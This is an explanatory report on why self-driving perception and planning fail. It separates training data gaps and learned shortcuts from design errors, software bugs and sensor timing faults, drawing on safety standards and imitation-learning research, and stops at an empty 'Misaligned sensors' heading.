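# What causes perception and planning failures in self-driving vehicles: training data gaps compared with software and sensor bugs

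## What are the parts of a self-driving system, and what counts as a root cause?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck that steers, brakes and watches the road without a person doing any of these things. Robotaxis are the best-known kind. The automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. SAE International, an engineering society, rates automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, a human driver still supervises, so the system counts as driver assistance.

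Every self-driving system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. A domain might be city streets in dry weather, or a set of motorway routes for trucks.

Classifying the causes of self-driving failures requires knowing what the system's parts are and which of them learn from data. It also requires more than the two explanations people tend to offer when a car hits something it should have avoided. One is that a trained model was not trained on the situation or learned the wrong thing about it. The other is that the ordinary software and sensor connections around the model had a bug.

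### From a sensor reading to the brakes

The parts of a self-driving system are easiest to see in Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, run by the Autoware Foundation, because their code is public. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the architecture the two systems shared in 2019.

Suppose a laser pulse from the car's lidar bounces off a stopped truck 80 metres ahead. The lidar times the echo, and half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. A small program attaches a timestamp to the reading. Calibration data, which record where the sensor sits on the car and which way it points, are then used to convert the reading into a position relative to the car. People wrote all of this code by hand. The timestamp matters because a car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers 2.5 metres in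 a tenth of a second, so a wrong timestamp puts the truck in the wrong place.

Next, perception turns sensor readings into a description of the objects, lanes and signals around the vehicle, mostly using learned models. Apollo runs one pipeline for the cameras and another for the lidar, both with convolutional neural networks, a type of model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. Each pipeline produces a list of obstacles, and a hand-written algorithm such as a Kalman filter, which weights each estimate by its uncertainty, merges the lists. Meanwhile, a localization component works out where the car is, mostly by classical geometry. It fits the lidar points to a stored high-definition map and combines the result with GPS.

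Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. Neural networks commonly do this too, by assigning a probability to each path an obstacle might take. For the stopped truck, the correct prediction is that it will stay where it is.

Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. In this architecture, the software finds the trajectory x that minimises an objective, such as ½xᵀQx + cᵀx, subject to constraints Ax ≤ b. Engineers choose the weights in Q and c, which trade smoothness against distance from the lane centre, and the constraints in A and b, which keep the car clear of the obstacles' predicted paths. If the truck is missing from the obstacle list, no constraint keeps the car away from it, and the solver can return an optimal path that runs straight through it. Control then uses standard feedback formulas to convert the path into steering, throttle and braking commands, which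 the car's internal message network, the CAN bus, carries to the machinery.

In 2019, the learned parts sat in the middle of the chain, with hand-written code at both ends. Since then, learning has extended to planning. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes one large model with two learned components: an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, built with Google's Gemini, for scenes that need more interpretation. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists driving actions among the model's outputs, along with predictions about other road users.

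Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further by developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's current design as a hybrid of the two approaches.

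An end-to-end network still needs ordinary code to capture images, timestamp them and send commands to the brakes. In Apollo, an engineer can check whether the truck was on the obstacle list that perception passes to planning. A pure end-to-end network need not produce such a list, so this check may not be possible. It also has fewer hand-written planning rules to get wrong, because it must learn what those rules encoded from the training data.

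### Five causes

Five causes cover most of the ways in which this chain breaks.

- A training data gap is a situation that is missing from the data a model learned from, or too rare there, or wrongly labelled.
- A learned shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails on the road.
- A design error is a hand-written rule or requirement that engineers implemented as they intended, but that was wrong for the situation.
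- A conventional software fault is an error in hand-written code, configuration or timing that makes the system depart from its design. Garcia and colleagues' catalogue of such mistakes includes missing condition checks, wrong assignments, misused memory and incorrect configuration files.
- A sensor interface fault is an error in the capture, timestamping, alignment or delivery of sensor readings to the driving software.

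Other conditions, such as the physical limits of sensors, can lie behind these failures. A camera records little on an unlit road. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also lists the optical quality of the windscreen in front of a camera and a mounting point that lets vibration add noise to a sensor's output. A sensing limit causes a crash only through someone's decision, either to let the car drive too fast for its sensor in that light, which is a design error, or to train a model on too few dark images, which is a data gap.

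Organisations can also contribute to failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separates data problems, model failures (such as shortcut learning) and interface failures from human and organisational conditions such as unclear escalation paths and weak change control. Those conditions affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure, and they can leave a known bug in place for months. After the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, American investigators named an inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

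### Malfunction and insufficiency

Whether a missed truck counts as a "fault" depends on the definition. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the terms error, fault and failure have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts a sequence in which an error shows up as a fault in the software, and the fault, when encountered as the program runs, can cause a failure to do the required job. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, use "fault" more broadly. By their definition, a neural network is faulty if it gives a wrong answer on an unfamiliar image, even when its code and hardware run without error.

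The car industry's standards classify that network differently. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards that arise when a component departs from its intended behaviour, for example because of a broken chip or a coding mistake. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). A table converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. For code, compliance requires written safety requirements, verification of each software unit and tests of the assembled whole, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). This work shows whether the software matches its design, which ISO 26262 assumes is safe.

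ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It covers functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises although nothing has malfunctioned. The specification may have been wrong or incomplete, or the system may perform too poorly in some conditions, for example because a detector copes badly with variations in sensor input. Under this scheme, a conventional software fault or a sensor interface fault is normally a malfunction, a design error is an insufficiency of specification, and data gaps and learned shortcuts are insufficiencies of performance. These categories are not sharply separated, since ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It justifies the separate standard by the different remedies they need.

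In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe a case where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 lead to different results. A Level 2 car offers hands-off driving on motorways only. Its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, the driver accepts the offer, and the car may leave its lane and hit something. Nothing has broken, but they show how a hidden learning problem could cause the mistake. They rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives a rating of QM under ISO 26262. This is largely because exposure is low, since at E4 the same severity and controllability would give ASIL B. ISO 21448 does not consider exposure at this step, so the developers must assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability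 are both above zero.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) repeats a criticism from earlier work that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 deals adequately with the problems specific to machine learning. ISO (2024) responded with ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components, extends ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, and adds a causal model of how those insufficiencies arise. It also defines a life cycle for datasets. Developers write requirements for the data, then design, build, verify, validate and maintain the dataset against them, and they link every safety requirement on the model to a requirement on the data. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the car's detector should tell "inside the domain" from "outside" at least 99 percent of the time, by day and by night. Linking such a requirement to the data lets a reviewer find a shortage of night-time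 images in the documentation before it causes problems on the road.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from error rates already derived from an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle, and that this derivation is missing for Level 3 systems. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

### Which single change would have prevented it?

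The standards classify hazards in advance. After a crash, an investigator needs a simpler test for the root cause, and a workable one is to look for the single change to the system that would have prevented the crash. The change has to leave the car able to do its job within its operational design domain, because otherwise keeping the car parked would count as a fix for every crash.

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at night at 25 metres per second towards a trailer lying on its side across the lane. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 12.5 metres before braking and about 52 metres while braking, so the system must decide to stop while the trailer is at least 65 metres away. To keep the car from braking for steam and plastic bags, its designers let it brake hard only for obstacles that both camera and lidar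 report. The car fails to stop, and any of the five causes could be responsible.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Single change that prevents the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Training data gap | No training image shows a trailer on its side. Lidar reports an obstacle; the camera network classes it as background. | Add labelled images of overturned trailers and retrain. |
| Learned shortcut | The training set has many overturned trailers, but photographers took every picture after the police arrived. The camera network learned to respond to flashing lights, and tonight there are none. | Add overturned trailers without flashing lights and retrain. |
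| Design error | Both sensors report the trailer. A rule discards stationary objects of unknown type at motorway speed, because overhead signs used to trigger the brakes. | Rewrite the rule. |
| Conventional software fault | Both sensors report the trailer. The design counts any object that overlaps the lane, but a missing check in the code assigns an object across two lanes to neither. | Add the check. |
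| Sensor interface fault | Lidar readings arrive 0.4 seconds old with fresh timestamps, which puts the trailer 10 metres farther away than the camera does. The software sees two unconfirmed objects. | Correct the timestamps. |

These crashes look the same to a bystander. The first two are hard to tell apart even for an engineer with access to the system, since the remedy for both is more data. The engineer can distinguish them by giving each network a picture of an overturned trailer beside a police car with its lights flashing. The network with the shortcut detects the trailer, while the one with the data gap will probably miss it again because it never trained on such a trailer in any light.

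The test's most common weakness is that it can identify more than one root cause. In three of the table's five rows (the data gap, the shortcut and the late timestamps), the crash also would not have happened if the car had braked for an obstacle that only lidar reported. An investigator could equally blame the agreement rule, which is a design error. One way to choose is to follow the chain forward from the sensor and name the first step whose output was wrong. This suits systems like Apollo, which have many intermediate outputs. Antonante and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely measure directly whether a module is failing, but they can check whether its output is plausible and agrees with other outputs. An end-to-end network may have very few intermediate outputs to check.

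The opposite problem arises when a car has two defects that are each enough to cause the crash, such as the late timestamps and the rule that discards stationary objects. If engineers correct only the timestamps, the rule still discards the trailer, and if they rewrite only the rule, the sensors still disagree. Neither change alone prevents the crash, so the test identifies no root cause, although the car clearly has two.

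A repair can also hide a gap in the training data. After the first crash in the table, the company might leave the network alone and add a rule to brake for any lidar object in the lane more than two metres wide. The car would then stop for the trailer, but its camera network would be no better at recognizing overturned vehicles. The same failure could recur with a motorcycle on its side, which is too narrow to trigger the rule. Anyone who inferred the cause from the repair would classify the crash as a design error. Telling the possible causes apart requires controlled replays of the event, which few public records include.

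If a test driver had seen the trailer and grabbed the wheel, the event would have been a disengagement, which is a switch from automated to human control during testing. Outsiders often treat disengagements as a rough proxy for near-misses. California's older definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology detected its own failure or where safety required the driver to take over at once. The annual reports that California DMV (2026) released in February covered more than 9 million test miles. The department dropped the measure in its new rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that the old requirement, which it describes as also capturing precautionary and routine interventions, gave no meaningful insight into safety.

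Its replacement counts only takeovers that follow a system failure serious enough to stop the car from driving reliably. Because the definition is based on a malfunction, it is unclear whether a network that ran correctly but missed a trailer would qualify. If it does, the manufacturer must describe the cause under headings such as weather, construction, "type of hardware issue" and "type of software issue". No heading separates a trained model from hand-written code, so unless the company volunteers more detail, at least four of the five trailer failures would be recorded as software issues.

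## How does a driving model learn the wrong lesson?

Training adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. For a perception network, an example is a camera image or lidar scan with labels that people have added. For a planner that imitates human drivers, it is a record of the scene together with what the driver did next. Either way, training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss

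(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output for example i, yᵢ is the recorded answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are.

Training code can work perfectly and still produce a car that hits things, because a low average loss over recorded examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the road. The average can be low even if the model fails in rare situations. The labels can be wrong, or the recordings can come from unrepresentative places. Even with good recordings, several rules may fit them equally well, and the loss does not favour the one a good driver follows.

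### Rare situations

Suppose an overturned trailer blocks a car's lane once every 2 million miles. A fleet that records 100 million miles collects 50 examples. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the fleet drives for 4 million hours. If each encounter lasts ten seconds, the 50 examples total 500 seconds, or about one second in every 29 million. A model that misses every trailer therefore has almost the same average loss as a model that misses none. Engineers can search their logs for such events and give them extra weight in training, but this does not make the 50 examples more varied. If one in ten trailers lies on an unlit road, the model has only five examples of that condition.

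Rarity also makes it hard to show that the model has learned. If it fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent, this falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so a developer needs about 300 encounters without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. On the road, that takes 600 million miles. A single failure raises the requirement to about 473 encounters, or roughly 950 million miles. Strictly speaking, every change to the model restarts the count. The roughly 9 million test miles in California's latest annual reports would include four or five such trailers. Simulated or staged encounters are much cheaper, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the artificial trailer resembles a real one.

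*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the root cause of the industry's safety problem is this rarity combined with the enormous variety of traffic scenes. Because there are so many kinds of rare event, cars meet them often. If there are 1,000 kinds and each occurs once in 2 million miles, a car meets one every 2,000 miles on average. But "root cause" is too strong, since some well-documented failures of trained models involve stop signs and red lights, which cars encounter every day.

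### Wrong and coarse labels

Fifty trailers in the training data help only if they are labelled correctly. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images, with a re-checked version. In the training images, it counts 17,371 objects with no box around them, 5,533 with a misaligned box and 829 with the wrong class. Most of the unlabelled objects are small; only 3,579 are at least 25 pixels tall, and 944 are taller than 40. During training, an unlabelled pedestrian normally counts as background, so the loss penalises the network for detecting them. Small objects in an image are often far away, and a fast car needs to detect distant objects early.

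Some labelling errors come from sensor timing. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and other vehicles keep moving during that time, but datasets usually give every labelled box in a scan the same reference time. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found that annotators had apparently fitted boxes to the lidar points without allowing for when the laser hit the object. In one example from the Argoverse 2 dataset, the box matched points recorded 30 milliseconds away from the reference time, which at 30 metres per second is an error of 0.9 metres. Errors across the datasets they examined reached 2.5 metres and were largest for fast-moving objects.

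Correcting the boxes changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically gains over its predecessor. Justo Miro and colleagues did not measure the effect on driving, but their finding makes data problems harder to separate from sensor problems, because a network trained on the uncorrected boxes could learn to misplace fast cars even if the timing of every sensor on its own vehicle were perfect.

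More training data helps with random label errors but not with systematic ones. If annotators draw boxes slightly too far left as often as too far right, the errors tend to cancel out over many examples. If the labelling method shifts the box around every fast car in the same direction, the model learns that shift, and more examples labelled the same way reinforce it.

Labels can also be accurate but too coarse. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described missing attributes, such as whether an object is partly hidden, and ambiguous boundaries between cars, trucks and vans. They also described workflows with no feedback loop, in which the same errors recur in successive rounds of labelling. If a dataset labels every truck only as "truck", a network has no direct way to learn that a towed truck can point one way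 and travel another. That distinction mattered when robotaxis hit a towed truck. Class labels also affect prediction, and before Uber's fatal crash in 2018 the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

### Roads that differ from the training data

A model may have plenty of correctly labelled examples from the wrong conditions. One practitioner in the 2025 interviews said that most datasets capture sunny weather. Statisticians call the mismatch between training and use a distribution shift.

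Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured its effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Behaviour cloning trains a planner to copy an expert's recorded actions. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated world, and the planner learned from 10 hours of its driving in one town. In their NoCrash test, the planner attempts 25 trips at each of three traffic levels. A trip fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time.

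| Traffic | Trips completed, training conditions | Trips completed, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty roads | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Other road users reduced the model's performance more than new scenery did. Performance fell by 55 percentage points when the model went from empty roads to dense traffic in the familiar town, and by 7 when it went to empty roads in the new town.

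NoCrash changes the town and the weather together, so it cannot show which detail made the planner fail. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this problem with 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one has a targeted change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven recent learned models were on average 22.8 percent lower on the altered routes. The success rate of a hand-written planner with access to the simulator's internal data fell by only 1.8 percent. This shows that the altered routes are solvable, but it is not a fair comparison with the learned models, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the planner to handle those routes.

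Scores dropped most on routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting because trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception cannot explain why it lost 69.5 percent of its score on the blocked roads. Another model, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to continue at full speed. All four models examined in detail fell from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road. In most cases the wall had a picture of a road printed on it, but one of the models had lidar, which measures a wall's distance regardless of what is printed on it.

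The pairs show that a small change to a scene can make a model fail even when it handled the original well. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to reliance on recurring patterns in CARLA instead of a general concept of free and occupied space. They do not argue that these figures carry over directly to real roads.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example of a driving model learning the wrong lesson. A network learns to drive from video that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network drives the car, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that relies on the light won't brake. If engineers cover the dashboard in the training video, the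 network has to predict braking from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

A driving model can learn the wrong lesson by treating something that accompanies or follows an action as its cause, an error called causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues attribute it to the way actions affect later observations. The previous observation and the expert's previous action both influence the current observation, which therefore contains traces of what the driver was just doing. A driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, so these traces predict the expert's current action well. Once the model is driving, the traces come from its own actions and no longer indicate what an expert would do.

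To test this, de Haan and colleagues gave networks their previous action as an extra input in several control tasks and video games. In the Atari game Pong, they printed that action as a symbol on the screen. Networks with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately than networks without it, but scored lower when they played.

They also pointed to earlier results by other researchers, who had trained two planners in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and given only one of them the car's past path. The planner with the history had lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but drove only about half as far. It also averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the counts varied widely in both cases. These results are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it, because the experiment had not tested for that cause.

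Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) dealt with the same problem at stop signs. Its planner's input was a top-down drawing of the road, with other road users as boxes and the car's own past positions as a trail of dots. In recordings of human driving, a car near a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, so the dots are closer together. A network can learn to stop when the dots bunch up, in which case it will never stop by itself. The researchers removed the trail from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the sign. Their final model behaved correctly in all 40 simulated test scenarios, 20 with stop signs and 20 without.

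*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of confusion the copycat problem, because the model repeats its previous action. Codevilla and colleagues found a version of it in NoCrash and named it the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary for the next moment, so low speed predicts no acceleration. Their planner would stop at a red light and then not start again.

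*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a planner can do with such cues alone. Its small network used no cameras, only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a navigation command. The test compared the network's planned path with the human driver's path in nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the planner never controls the car. Over three seconds, the small network's average error was 0.35 metres. Two prominent camera-based planners, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they also received data on the car's own motion.

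One reason is that 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Li and colleagues also fed VAD blank images. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank images are the stronger evidence, since any sensible planner should plan a shorter path at a lower speed. The choice of metric also mattered, because the network without cameras did worse than UniAD when Li and colleagues measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road (2.93 percent compared with 1.59 percent).

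### Errors that compound

A planner trained to imitate human drivers can fail even if it has learned no shortcut, because each small mistake changes the situation it faces next. A human driver who stays in the centre of the lane produces no recordings of how to return from the edge, so a planner that drifts there has no example to imitate.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage from earlier work by two of them. Suppose that the model errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the drive lasts T steps. Then

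J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the model's expected total cost and J(π\*) is the expert's. One factor of T counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that each mistake can spoil.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second), the model makes an average of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes in situations the expert would recognise. If it recovers from each one immediately, the extra cost is 0.1. If each mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, the bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10. At 1,000 steps, linear growth gives an extra cost of 1, while the quadratic bound reaches 1,000, the highest cost possible. The bound is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that errors do grow this way in some problems.

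They also show when the growth would stay linear. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert then takes over, and ε is the model's error rate in the situations it gets into itself. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which in the example above is 0.1 for u = 1 and 1 for u = 10.

The DAgger training method lets the model drive, records the situations it ends up in, has an expert label each one with the right action, and retrains the model on all the data collected so far. It then repeats the cycle. With a real car, this can mean getting into dangerous situations in order to label them.

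Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, but these were not enough for pure imitation, so they created the missing situations artificially. They took recorded paths, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, rotated the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. In 20 simulated scenarios that started with the car off-centre and approaching a bend, the planner trained without the artificial examples never recovered. Every version trained with them recovered in at least the slower half of the scenarios, and the best two recovered in all 20.

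In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved that ordinary behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss can have linear rather than quadratic growth in error. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model uses the same policy at every step, and that this type of model can represent the expert's policy exactly.

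But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in some problems that seem benign. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that guarantees for discrete actions rely on a measure of closeness to the expert that can't be achieved in continuous control. The more pessimistic result is probably more relevant to driving, but it describes a worst case, so it doesn't predict how often any particular car will drift out of its lane.

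### Do current models still take shortcuts?

Newer benchmarks keep planners from scoring well through the simplest shortcut, which is to rely only on the car's own motion. NAVSIM leaves out trivial scenes, simulates a planner's path for four seconds, and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A simple network that receives only the car's motion scores 66.4 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner.

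*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found another shortcut. The study replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. After some retraining, the planner scored 91.1 with information about the road layout and where traffic tended to be heavy, but none about the cars and pedestrians actually present.

Without current images, DrivoR still avoided most collisions, partly by driving cautiously where traffic was likely. The car's initial motion also helped, because braking at the start of a four-second test indicates that something is ahead. The result is evidence about NAVSIM more than about DrivoR, since a planner that can manage without current images may still use them when it has them. The same image substitution caused much larger drops on two other benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the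 simulation continuously responds to the planner's actions.

A more direct test shows that at least one recent model underuses what its cameras record. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied Alpamayo-1.5, which takes in camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then produces a path. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1 percent of the planned paths ran into it, even though a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly from the model's internal visual representation.

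The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached the car ahead. In 24 scenes reconstructed from real drives, that car stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal driving, and hit the stopped car in 13 of the scenes.

Cercola and colleagues removed the model's inputs one at a time to find out what controlled its speed. Removing the record of its own motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras, even in clips of unusual events such as roadworks and dense crowds. The model's written reasoning had little influence on the plan. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Senna, another driving model they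 tested, chose to slow or stop 12 percent of the time whether or not a stopped vehicle was ahead.

All of the hazards in these tests were synthetic. On logged real scenes with objects near the car's path, where no braking was necessary, only 2.5 percent of Alpamayo's plans overlapped an object. Real recordings contain very few cases in which a moving car must brake for something stationary in its lane, because human drivers usually avoid getting into that position. A model that learns the shortcut "carry on at your current speed" therefore sees few recordings that contradict it.

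Tests of driving models that use language provide similar evidence. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) compares these models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Training for driving lowered scores on questions about cause and effect by 2 to 34 percentage points, and across models there was no statistical link between the quality of answers and of driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that when practice at "what if" reasoning improves a model's driving scores, it is unclear whether the model has learned causes or only patterns of language.

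These are all research or openly studied models. Their results show that the problem persists in modern designs, but not how common it is in commercial robotaxis, which have additional sensors and safety checks. Standard scores would not settle that either, because, as *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out, a low open-loop error is weak evidence that a planner is using the scene.

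### Which failures would more examples cure?

Whether "not enough training data" is a useful diagnosis depends on the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Effect of more data of the same kind | What else can work |
|---|---|---|
| Rare situation | Helps, but slowly | Targeted searches of logs, simulated or staged examples |
| Distribution shift | Little, unless the new data come from the new conditions | Collection in other places, seasons and traffic |
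| Random label errors | Tend to average out | Re-checking labels |
| Systematic or coarse labels | Teaches the same error more firmly | New labelling rules or classes |
| Learned shortcut | Little, while the misleading cue still predicts the answer | Examples that break the pattern, or a change of input or objective |
| Compounding error | Lowers the error per step, but not how far each error spreads | Examples of recovery, or corrections of the model's own driving |

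The clearest evidence that more data doesn't always help comes from Codevilla and colleagues, who trained their planner on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results. The share of trips that failed because of the inertia problem rose with the amount of data, because the extra hours mostly contained more of the same ordinary driving. When they trained the same planner 12 times with different random starting points, success in dense traffic varied by as much as 42 percent. Given that variation, and because they averaged only four training runs for each amount of data, the exact ranking is uncertain. Driving in a small simulated town also runs out of variety much sooner than driving by a real fleet, and measured scaling laws for driving models need to be considered separately.

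Changing the training objective did help. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action, which encouraged it to use visual evidence such as traffic lights and free space. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate in dense traffic from 13 to 24 percent, although some cars still failed to restart.

Bansal and colleagues added penalties for overlapping other objects or leaving the road, and they switched off the reward for imitation in a random half of the examples. On a street with a parked car, this version hit the car in 10 percent of trials, while their other versions hit it about half the time. It drove better than the plain imitation model but had a larger error in an open-loop comparison with human paths, so a developer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the worse model.

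Changing the inputs is another option. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the speed shortcut to architectures that mix the car's own motion into the visual features early. It proposes a separate branch that plans from the scene alone. If that diagnosis is right, the failure began with an engineer's decision about where to connect an input, but an investigator would find no bug in the code because the error would appear only in the trained weights.

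Cercola and colleagues reduced collisions without changing Alpamayo's weights. While the model was generating its path, they applied a mathematical penalty for continuing past a safe stopping point. Given the obstacle's exact position, this cut the share of paths that ran into it from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and the remaining failures were too close to the obstacle to stop in time. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The cause of these collisions could be a missing hand-written constraint as easily as a badly trained model, if the test is which single change would have prevented them.

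But the simulator supplied the exact position, which a real car would have to estimate. When Cercola and colleagues estimated the position from the model's own visual representation, the penalty still worked well at new CARLA sites, where 11.7 percent of paths hit the obstacle, compared with 65.0 percent without the penalty. The estimator failed in a different simulator. Even after they refitted it there, it did not reliably distinguish a stopped car blocking the lane from a moving car ahead.

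## How do timing and sensor faults cause crashes?

Even if a well-trained network recognises every object correctly, the car can steer towards the wrong place when sensor readings arrive late, have the wrong timestamp or come from a camera that has shifted on its mount. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the size of the errors these sensor interface faults cause. Related faults occur closer to the steering, where software executes an outdated command or a health check shuts down a working system.

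### Late data and wrong clocks

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its software treats a lidar scan that old as current, it misplaces the car by 3 metres relative to everything fixed to the road. The error is the closing speed multiplied by the age of the data. For an oncoming car at the same speed, the closing speed is 60 metres per second, so the error is 6 metres. For a car ahead moving in the same direction at the same speed, the closing speed and the error are both zero. A timing fault can therefore go unnoticed through hours of steady motorway traffic and matter only when something ahead has stopped.

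Software can easily correct late data if the timestamp is right. It subtracts the capture time from the current time and moves each object to where it should be by now. The remaining error comes from any change of speed during the delay. For a vehicle braking at 6 metres per second squared, a 0.1-second delay leaves an error of ½ × 6 × 0.1² = 0.03 metres. The car still travels 3 metres further before it can respond to anything new. If the timestamp is wrong, the software makes the wrong correction or none, and the full 3-metre position error remains.

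Clock drift is one source of wrong timestamps. Each sensor and computer keeps time with its own quartz crystal, and a crystal that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 72 milliseconds in an hour. The devices stay synchronised by exchanging messages over the car's network. If those messages stop and the fault goes undetected, a car that set off with accurate clocks can misplace stationary objects by 2.2 metres at motorway speed an hour later.

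A clock error that changes between frames also distorts the software's estimate of an object's speed. An object that moves 3 metres in 100 milliseconds is travelling at 30 metres per second. If the timestamps are 110 milliseconds apart, the software calculates about 27 metres per second.

### Misaligned sensors

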